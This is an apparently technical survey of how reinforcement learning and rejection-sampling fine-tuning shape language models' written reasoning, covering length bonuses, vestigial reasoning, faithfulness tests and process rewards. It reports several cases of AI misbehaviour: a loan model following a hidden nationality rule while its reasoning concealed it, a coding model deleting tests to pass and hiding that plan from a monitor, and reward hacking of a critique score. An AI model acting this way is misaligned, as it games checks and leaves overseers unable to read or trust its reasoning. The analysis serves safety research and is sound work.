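### What the conditional bonus still allows

The conditional bonus doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning either. A correct guess after 900 tokens of filler gets a reward of 1.18, the same as a correct judgement after 900 tokens of careful argument. The bonus can even reward text that makes the model less accurate. If short responses are right 80% of the time and long ones 70%, their expected rewards are 0.816 and 0.826, so training would favour the long ones.

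The bonus also drops to zero at 1,000 tokens, so a correct response of 999 tokens earns almost 1.20 and one of 1,000 tokens earns 1. A correct response of 1,200 tokens therefore earns slightly less than a correct bare answer. Dong and colleagues describe the bonus as capped at the target, but a capped bonus would stay at 0.2 for longer responses. The drop probably did little harm on tasks where the untrained model wrote about 300 tokens, but it would discourage necessary reasoning on problems that need more than 1,000.

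The trained model's F1 of 0.851 was well above that of the untrained model with reasoning, so training did improve performance on the task, but the score doesn't show that the 980 tokens were responsible. Dong and colleagues leave to future work whether the reasoning reflects how the model decides. They could have run a quick check by forcing the trained model to answer immediately. A score near 0.851 would mean that the model had learned to do the task without the text and wrote it only because the bonus rewarded it.

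Bonuses of this type are older than the Netflix study. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) used one to train a small video model. The model could earn up to 0.5 for length and 1 for a correct answer, and the bonus was likewise meant to encourage longer reasoning only when the answer was right.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, any length rule applies only to correct responses, because wrong ones never enter the training set. For instance, a developer could train on the longest correct response that fits under a cap without teaching the model to write long wrong ones. But responses with filler followed by a correct guess would still be included, and on a yes/no task with balanced labels, half of all guesses are correct.

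### Vestigial reasoning

A model may keep writing reasoning it doesn't need even when training doesn't reward length. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, compares such text to a vestigial organ, which once had a use and persists because nothing removes it. According to the post, reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful response, including text that accompanied a correct answer without helping to produce it. Meanwhile, the model may learn to get the answer directly from the question. Useful and useless reasoning are then followed by equally good answers, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them, and the text stays roughly as it was at that point.

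This is the equal-accuracy case of the odds rule. Slight pressure towards short responses would remove the unneeded text, and a length bonus would preserve it.

The post's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented loan applications. The model earned up to 2 points for the correct recommendation, 0.5 for the layout and 0.5 for a valid answer. Under a hidden rule, the correct recommendation was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and then followed it in 99.5% of new cases.

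The model's reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. It discussed income, expenses and employment, and drew whatever conclusion the rule required. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it treated a yearly shortfall of $1,090 as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

Arditi then forced the trained model to begin with its recommendation, as the post's author had requested. The model followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post's author concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

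That conclusion is too strong. Guessing would score 50%, so without reasoning the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over chance. A second experiment by Arditi and colleagues also counts against it. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the question, kept the reasoning, and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had ignored its reasoning and used the nationality in the question, nearly all of them would have flipped.

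The results are compatible if the written assessment passes on a decision that it didn't produce. The model reads "Canadian", writes a favourable assessment, and then recommends approval because the assessment is favourable. When it can't write an assessment, it often goes directly from "Canadian" to approval. The written reasoning is therefore partly dispensable, but it still determines the recommendation when it's there. With longer training, the direct route might take over, since a badly worded assessment can't disrupt it.

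### Objections to the idea

One commenter on the post doubted that a model trained on answers alone, with a length penalty, would keep its vestigial reasoning on questions like those in training. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but expected the loan model to write nothing at all. The author would rather keep the text as a record, though an unreliable one, of what the model used to consider.

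Another commenter pointed out that many problems, such as a proof that takes 20 lines, are too hard to solve without intermediate steps. The author replied that part of the text could still be unnecessary, because a model might be able to do five steps at once and write all 20 anyway. This is plausible, but the loan rule depends on a single word in the question, so the experiment provides no evidence about proofs.

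A third objection concerned an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. The model planned this briefly and openly when it was trained on outcomes alone, but it first wrote a long and apparently pointless attempt at the task when a monitor penalized such plans. The commenter asked why useless text would persist only in the second case. The author suggested that responses tend to open with some kind of plan, but conceded that the difference might be chance.

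The other loan experiments give some support to the basic mechanism. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and checked whether the untrained model was more often correct when its reasoning used the relevant attribute. Training tended to make such reasoning more common when the model had been correct more often with it, and to suppress it when the model had been correct less often. The changes were small, and most of what the model wrote before training survived even though its decisions had changed completely.

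### Deleting, rewording and replacing the reasoning

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) defines three tests of whether written reasoning matters. Each test changes the reasoning and compares the probability of the model's original answer before and after the change.

- Deleting the reasoning tests whether the model needs any text.
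- Rewording it tests whether the model depends on the exact words, as it would if they contained a hidden code.
- Replacing it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task tests whether the content matters or only the extra computation that writing allows.

If $p$ is the original probability and $q$ the probability without reasoning, the deletion score is

$$\frac{\log p-\log q}{-(\log p+\log q)}.$$

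The score is 0 when deletion makes no difference and approaches 1 when the answer becomes impossible. It exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. If the answer's probability falls from 99% to 95%, the score is 0.67, although the model would almost always give the same answer. It therefore helps to look at the probabilities as well.

Liu and colleagues checked the tests on models they had deliberately damaged through ordinary fine-tuning. One model learned to justify an answer already stated in the prompt, another to write its reasoning in code, and a third to write about an unrelated task before answering. The test matched to each fault generally detected it, but some did so sooner than others, and the signal from the rewording test sometimes faded as training continued.

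### The test on models trained for correct answers

The study by Yu and colleagues covers more tasks than the loan experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an answer-only reward, separately on each of 40 tasks such as geometry, matrix manipulation and small Sudoku puzzles. Then they cut the reasoning off after every token and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer at that point. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$, their score is

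$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T).$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 when measured in bits. If the model gives 27 a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and never changes it, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on, CIR is about 0.27.

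CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that in such cases the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to reason, but the score alone doesn't establish this. If a model solved the problem in the first tenth of its text and used the rest to check its answer, with the same probabilities as before, its CIR would be only 0.05, even though it needed the reasoning to find the answer.

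A second experiment strengthens their interpretation. They trained the same model to answer without reasoning and compared its final accuracy with that from training with reasoning. On tasks where CIR was below 0.15 and another model also couldn't get much from the reasoning, the model trained without reasoning was on average 5 points more accurate. On the remaining tasks, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

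The small Sudoku puzzles provide an example of this unused text. The trained model writes that it will find the missing numbers by making sure that no digit repeats in a row, column or block, then gives its answer without first placing any digits. That sentence is more than 180 characters long, so it would pass the 100-character rule. Training with Dr. GRPO produced nearly the same sentence.

Reasoning length did correlate with CIR, at 0.7 across tasks for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a very short block is a reasonable warning sign. The correlation doesn't mean that forcing a model to write more will make it use what it writes, and the filler produced by the target penalty suggests that it won't.

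Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend on the hardest MATH problems, where the same training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. In the 40-task experiment, CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Answer-only rewards seem to preserve useful reasoning when the model can't succeed without it.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a replacement test on other models trained by reinforcement learning for correct answers. For each of 128 responses, the researchers replaced the reasoning with text of similar length written for five other questions. The original answer became less likely on average for every model, so the content of the reasoning made some difference. But this is weak evidence that the original reasoning helped, because reasoning about a different question can mislead a model that would have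 answered correctly with no reasoning.

### What these tests can't show

A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound or honest. The loan model's assessments influenced its recommendations even though they hid the real criterion. The audio model's "sheep" might also pass a replacement test, so deleting it would be a better test. Liu and colleagues note that a model can pass all three of their tests even if its reasoning isn't fully faithful.

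A model that has always reasoned may do badly when forced to answer at once simply because it has never seen that format. In the loan experiment, changing only the prompt raised the score without reasoning from 73.6% to 81.3%. Training a separate model to answer directly avoids this problem, but it shows whether the task requires reasoning, not whether the original model uses it.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have a second way of reaching the answer that it uses only when the reasoning is missing, as the loan model apparently did. Reporting results by difficulty would also show whether the model needs its reasoning only on hard questions.

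All the tests on answer-trained models used reinforcement learning. They would be easy to apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the loop already stores sampled responses with their answers. After each round, developers could delete the reasoning from a few hundred correct responses, ask the new model to answer again, and compare the share it still gets right with the previous round's. If that share kept rising while accuracy with reasoning stayed the same, the model would be relying less on its written reasoning, even if every response still passed the format and length rules.

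## Does rewarding the reasoning itself preserve it?

Filler can satisfy format and length rules, so some researchers use a process reward, which depends on the content of the intermediate steps. This idea predates models that reason between tags. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer, using GSM8K and a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

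The answer-only method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with five worked examples in the prompt, 96 samples per problem and up to five rounds. The alternative was fine-tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which include every step.

They also trained two reward models to score a solution after each step. The answer-trained model learned from whether each sampled solution reached the right answer, and the step-trained model from human annotators who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Either model could pick the highest-scoring of 96 solutions at test time, or replace the answer check in selecting training data.

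Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer. The last column gives the share of those solutions with at least one faulty step.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions at test time | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty reasoning behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only filter | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
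| Human solutions, then answer-only filter | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Answer-only filter | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions, then selection by answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then selection by step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

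With majority voting, training with the answer-only filter led to almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, but the reasoning behind them was faulty more often. But the filter doesn't seem to have damaged reasoning that was already good. When the model had first learned from human solutions, the share of faulty reasoning barely changed with answer filtering (11.4% before and 12.1% after).

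These percentages are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The low figures in the lower rows are also due largely to how solutions were selected at test time. Selecting them with a reward model cut faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4% without changing the model that wrote them.

The reward model trained only on answer labels did about as well as the step-trained one. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warn that it may be specific to this dataset. One possible reason is that a visible mistake in the steps is the best available clue that the final answer will be wrong.

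The study measured whether the written reasoning was correct, not whether there was any. A response to the baker's problem consisting only of "The answer is 27" would count as a perfect solution because it has no faulty step. A reward model trained on steps might still give higher scores to solutions with written steps, because it can easily check "6 × 12 = 72" but would have to solve the whole problem to check 27 as reliably.

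### When a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning

A right answer says little about the reasoning if bad reasoning often leads to it too. Suppose a share $s$ of responses contain sound reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the rest reach it with probability $g$. Among the responses that pass an answer-only filter, the share with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

If 60% of responses are sound and an unsound one is right 1% of the time, 99% of the accepted responses are sound. On a question with two possible answers, an unsound response might be right half the time, which would lower the share to 75%.

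Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, looked for this difference in existing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared models' MATH-500 solutions with reference solutions and very rarely found invalid reasoning behind a right answer. In the other task, models chose the better of two chat responses and wrote a critique explaining why. The rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for such judgements. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but its critique praised that answer's structure and called both answers accurate. The human annotator had found factual errors in the other answer.

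Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't resemble the human annotator's, but two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. A valid solution to a mathematics problem is easier to recognise. Uesato's raters also found considerably more faulty reasoning behind right answers in mathematics, although their model was much older and GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, which may be easier to reach by chance.

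The basic point still holds for any task with few possible answers, such as Netflix's yes/no judgements and the audio models' multiple-choice questions.

### Paying extra for a good critique

Wang and colleagues added a second check to the reward. Let $S$ be the similarity between the main points of the model's critique and those of a human critique, as measured by GPT-5 mini. The process reward $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if $S$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

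$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid,}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A good critique earns nothing if the choice is wrong. Wang and colleagues justify this by their finding that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

Under GRPO, the effect depends on how hard the question is. If all four sampled responses make the right choice, two with good critiques and two with bad ones, an answer-only reward gives all four an advantage of zero. Adding the critique reward gives the responses with good critiques an advantage of +1 and those with bad ones −1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If instead two of the four choices are wrong, and only one of the right ones has a good critique, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the rewards are 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the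 advantages are about 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. Training still makes the right choice with a bad critique more likely, but less so than the right choice with a good critique.

In GRPO training on a dataset with human critiques, two distilled DeepSeek models made more accurate choices with this reward than with the answer-only one. The advantage appeared after about 70 steps and lasted to the end of the run. The study evaluated only the critiques, which come at the end of longer reasoning. It therefore supports the claim that a process reward can improve judgements, but provides little evidence about whether the rest of the reasoning survives.

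Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues used the examples that had them to train another model to predict the reward. They then used its predictions for the other examples. They kept updating this model during training because the critiques it scored kept changing. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for every example.

### Criteria that change during training

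In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, training an audio model with plain GRPO reduced its responses to almost nothing. The paper's remedy, AudioRubrics, grades each response against a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and applies the criteria. It receives the recording, the question and the correct answer, so it can check whether the reasoning mentions a sound that is really in the recording.

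Before training, Gemini writes one criterion for each of several aspects of a good response. At each training step, it then updates the list for every question in the batch:

1. It compares the eight sampled responses and proposes up to three new criteria, which may describe flaws to avoid.
2. It judges every response on every criterion.
3. The program drops any criterion on which all eight responses got the same verdict, and keeps at most five of those that separate the responses best.
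4. Gemini assigns the remaining criteria weights that add up to 1.

If $b_k$ is 1 when a response does well on criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight, the rubric score is $\sum_k w_k b_k$. For a response with $\ell$ tokens of reasoning, the total reward is

$$R=0.9\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}+0.5\sum_k w_k b_k+0.15\left(1-\frac{\ell}{256}\right).$$

The last term subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token, so text that meets no criterion lowers the reward. Without this penalty, a model could keep adding text that might meet another criterion. Meeting a criterion with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for about 171 tokens.

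The reward should prevent the "sheep" kind of collapse because a correct answer earns about 1.15 with one word of reasoning that meets no criteria, but 1.53 with 200 tokens of reasoning that meet every criterion.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for 400 steps with a cap of 1,024 tokens. With both the rubric and the length term, response length stabilized instead of falling to nearly zero or growing without limit. The accuracy figures below are percentages on three audio benchmarks.

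| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| GRPO with the initial criteria only | 76.2 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with changing criteria | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with changing criteria and the length term | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

This is the clearest case in which a process reward prevented the loss of written reasoning. But plain GRPO improved accuracy on all three benchmarks while removing nearly all the text, and the complete method added only about three more points. Those points are hard to attribute to the longer reasoning, because Gemini's verdicts also gave the model information about the recordings that the answer key doesn't contain. The researchers also seem to have chosen the weights of the rubric and length terms by their results on these same benchmarks, which would slightly inflate the measured gain.

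The grader's quality mattered more than having a rubric. When GPT-audio-1.5 replaced Gemini as the grader, accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO. GPT-audio-1.5 scores 74.9% on MMAU and 63.4% on MMSU, about the same as the model trained with plain GRPO, so on those tasks it was grading a model roughly as accurate as itself.

Unlike the critique reward, the rubric also rewards good reasoning when the answer is wrong. Under its formula, 200 tokens of reasoning that meet every criterion would receive a higher reward than a one-word response that meets none, even if the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. Meeting the criteria requires evidence from the recording, so such a large drop is unlikely, but the reward can still preserve reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy.

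Dropping criteria also has a drawback. If all eight responses describe the sounds in the audio, a criterion that rewards this can't affect GRPO's advantages, but it would matter again as soon as some responses stopped doing it. AudioRubrics keeps only the surviving criteria for the next time the question comes up, so Gemini would have to detect that some responses lacked these descriptions and propose the criterion again.

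### Thinking stagnation

A model can keep its full-length reasoning and still learn almost nothing about how to reason. Li, Pang and Yu (2026) call this "thinking stagnation" in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*. They studied open-ended questions, which have no answer key, so a reward model scores the response.

In their test, one model writes the thinking, and another reads it as if it were its own and writes the answer. They first tried this with Qwen3 models of different sizes. On hard MATH problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was right 67% of the time with its own thinking and 82.5% with the 8B model's. The 8B model reached 83.5% with the same thinking, so the size of the model that wrote the answer hardly mattered. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, both the thinking and the model that wrote the answer mattered. The small model's win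 rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 46% with its own thinking to 57% with the 8B model's. When the 8B model also wrote the answer, the win rate was 68%.

Li and colleagues then used the swap to see what reinforcement learning had changed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and combined the thinking and answering of the versions from before and after training. ExpertQA is a set of questions from specialists in many fields.

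| Thinking from | Answer from | Reward on ExpertQA | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 0.1842 | 55.0 |
| Trained model | Untrained model | 0.1849 | 62.6 |
| Untrained model | Trained model | 0.2148 | 62.5 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 0.2182 | 64.2 |

On ExpertQA, the new thinking alone accounts for 2% of the improvement and the new way of answering for 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that polishing the answer was a shortcut to a higher reward, so the reward put little pressure on the thinking. The pattern was milder in two other small models, where the new thinking alone raised the reward by 7% in one and 11% in the other, compared with 30% and 25% for the fully trained models.

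They contrast this with MATH, where they attribute most of the gain to the thinking. The thinking accounts for 7.6 of the 9.2 points, but the new way of answering alone accounts for 7.5. The trained model may have learned to correct weak thinking while writing out the solution. The MATH result shows that thinking can improve under an answer-only reward, but not that the higher score depends on better thinking.

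### Updating only the thinking

The remedy, called START, doesn't grade the thinking at all. The model writes its thinking and its answer, and the reward depends on the answer as before. In the first phase, however, the update applies only to the thinking tokens:

$$\sum_i M_i\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i}),\qquad M_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{for thinking tokens,}\\0&\text{for answer tokens.}\end{cases}$$

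Here $A$ is the advantage and $s_i$ is the $i$-th token. Like Twist, START masks part of the loss, but it leaves out the answer rather than the empty reasoning block. A second phase of ordinary GRPO then trains both the reasoning and the answer.

In Li and colleagues' own results, the model raised its reward partly by adjusting its answers, although they say the masking prevents this. After the first phase, the new thinking with the old way of answering raised the reward on ExpertQA by 0.0046, and the old thinking with the new way of answering raised it by 0.0055. The same weights produce the thinking and the answers, so training one changes the other.

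START improved the thinking somewhat. When the untrained model wrote answers from each method's thinking, START's thinking led to the better answer on 68% of questions. After both phases, START's complete responses beat plain GRPO's in 59% of comparisons. The thinking accounted for about 9% of the total gain in reward, up from 2%, so most of the improvement still came from the answers. The model identified the user's needs in its thinking in 90% of cases, up from 55% under plain GRPO.

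Developers could use the same mask in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, though Li and colleagues tested it only with reinforcement learning. Developers would keep the responses with correct answers and train only on the reasoning tokens. A bare answer without tags would contribute nothing to the loss, so it couldn't teach the model to skip its reasoning. An empty pair of tags would still teach the model to leave its reasoning empty unless developers masked the tags too, and a reasoning block containing only "27" would remain a valid training example.

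### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer more likely

A reward can also measure whether the reasoning helps the model predict the right answer, without a human or a second model to judge it. In the earlier notation, with question $x$, reasoning $r$ and reference answer $y^*$, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use

$$R=\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,r).$$

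After the model writes its reasoning, the program computes how likely the model would be to write the reference answer next, without needing to sample an answer. This works even for a long proof or essay, where hardly any response would match the reference word for word.

The logarithm matters for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. A reward equal to that probability would be effectively zero, whatever the reasoning. The logarithm is about −139, and it rises noticeably if the reasoning makes even a few tokens easier to predict.

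The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,r)\big].$$

The first part makes helpful reasoning more likely, as in reinforcement learning. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answer, which is placed after the model's own reasoning.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general requests with mostly long answers. The table gives average reasoning lengths in tokens. These include a few formatting tokens, so a response without any reasoning has a length of 5.

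| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B, before → after | Qwen2.5 3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 327 → 299 | 222 → 381 |
| DeepScaleR | 355 → 437 | 218 → 533 |
| NuminaProof | 474 → 9 | 226 → 5 |
| Alpaca | 134 → 14 | 84 → 17 |

On the two datasets with short answers, the reasoning first shrank and then recovered. Under greedy decoding, the models were about as accurate as those trained with a plain correctness reward, or slightly better. On the other two datasets, the reasoning almost disappeared and did not recover. The models ended up predicting the reference answers as well as models fine-tuned on those answers without reasoning.

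Where answers couldn't be verified, training removed the reasoning even though the reward depended entirely on how useful that reasoning was. Before training, the reasoning made the reference answers harder to predict. A proof was more likely given the question alone than given the question and the model's own reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions, the longer ones also tended to make the reference answer less likely, so writing less was the quickest way for the model to increase its reward.

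The logarithm may add to this pressure. Suppose a bare answer always gives the reference a probability of 0.3, while reasoning raises it to 0.9 in 60% of samples but goes wrong in the rest and lowers it to 0.01. Reasoning helps on average, because the mean probability rises to 0.54. But the mean logarithm is −1.9 with reasoning and −1.2 without it, so the log-probability reward favours the bare answer. This would fit the initial dip on mathematics, which occurred with the logarithm but not with the plain probability. It can't be the whole explanation, because a variant that averages over four samples before taking the logarithm also lost nearly all its reasoning on proofs and general requests.

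Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to accustom Llama to its own reasoning by first fine-tuning it on the reference proofs, each preceded by the model's reasoning. They left the reasoning out of the loss. In the training that followed, reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of collapsing, but the proofs became no easier to predict than with ordinary fine-tuning. They note that an earlier study eventually got better results than ordinary fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training.

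A proof is written reasoning, so a model that goes straight to the proof still writes out its steps. The chemistry answers in Twist's study also contained their own reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a long answer may also let the model work things out internally as it writes. The reward has another limit on long answers: it measures how well the model predicts one particular wording, so reasoning that leads to a different but equally good proof would receive little reward.

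The mathematics runs also used a small penalty for diverging from the original model, while the main runs on proofs and general requests used none. When the researchers added a stronger penalty to the latter runs, more reasoning survived but the reference answers became less likely.

### The price of a grader

Step-by-step labels are expensive. Uesato's annotators produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. Those counts exclude about a fifth of the data, which the researchers removed because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous. Harder subjects need annotators with more expertise, and if a model's reasoning changes during training, the existing labels may soon no longer fit it.

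Language models are cheaper but less reliable graders. Wang and colleagues tested several on 49 critiques they had checked by hand. Without a human critique of the same example for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly and GPT-5 mini only 49%. With one, they judged 92% and 86% correctly. So GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model, was useful only when a person had already written a good critique.

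Models can also exploit the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues got their most accurate results from recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. They didn't train with it because it tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task better. Recall doesn't penalize irrelevant points, so a model can presumably raise it by listing as many criticisms as possible. They used F1 instead, which also penalizes points that the human didn't make.

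A harder problem is that written reasoning can meet the criteria without having led to the answer. The loan model wrote sensible assessments of income and expenses while following a hidden rule about nationality. A grader that checked those assessments for relevance and clarity would probably have approved them. Step labels and rubrics evaluate only the text, so they can't show whether the model used it to reach its answer.

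The log-probability reward does measure the reasoning's effect on the answer, but it can also be high when the reasoning merely states the answer. If the reasoning block contains only "27", the model will almost certainly write 27 next, and the reward will be close to its maximum. The audio model's "sheep" would therefore score about as well as a full description of the recording.

### Rewarding presence instead of content

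Rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less useful for oversight, because the model may learn to write what a grader approves of and leave out what led to its answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the reasoning during training.

Rejection sampling can create the same problem without any negative reward. If the loan model had admitted in a few responses that nationality decided the case, and developers had rejected those responses, the remaining examples would all have followed the rule and hidden it. Fine-tuning on them would have taught the model to follow the rule without admitting it.

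A rule that only requires some reasoning avoids this pressure, because it treats an honest admission and a cover story the same way. That is an advantage over a rubric for a developer who wants to read the reasoning later. But the rule also accepts filler, as the length bonuses did, and reasoning that the model no longer uses. It preserves a place where the model could record how it reached its answer, but doesn't ensure that the record is accurate.

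START and the log-probability reward offer a compromise because, like Modality-Aware Policy Optimization, they don't need a grader that reads the reasoning. These methods still influence what the model writes. If the reward model overrates confident answers, START could reinforce thinking about how to sound confident. But the model earns no direct reward for making that thinking look better than it is, so it has less incentive to hide it.

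Requiring reasoning can also make performance worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a penalty for each token below a minimum length, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. The models kept writing reasoning on proofs and general requests, but they predicted the reference answers less well than when they were free to drop the reasoning.
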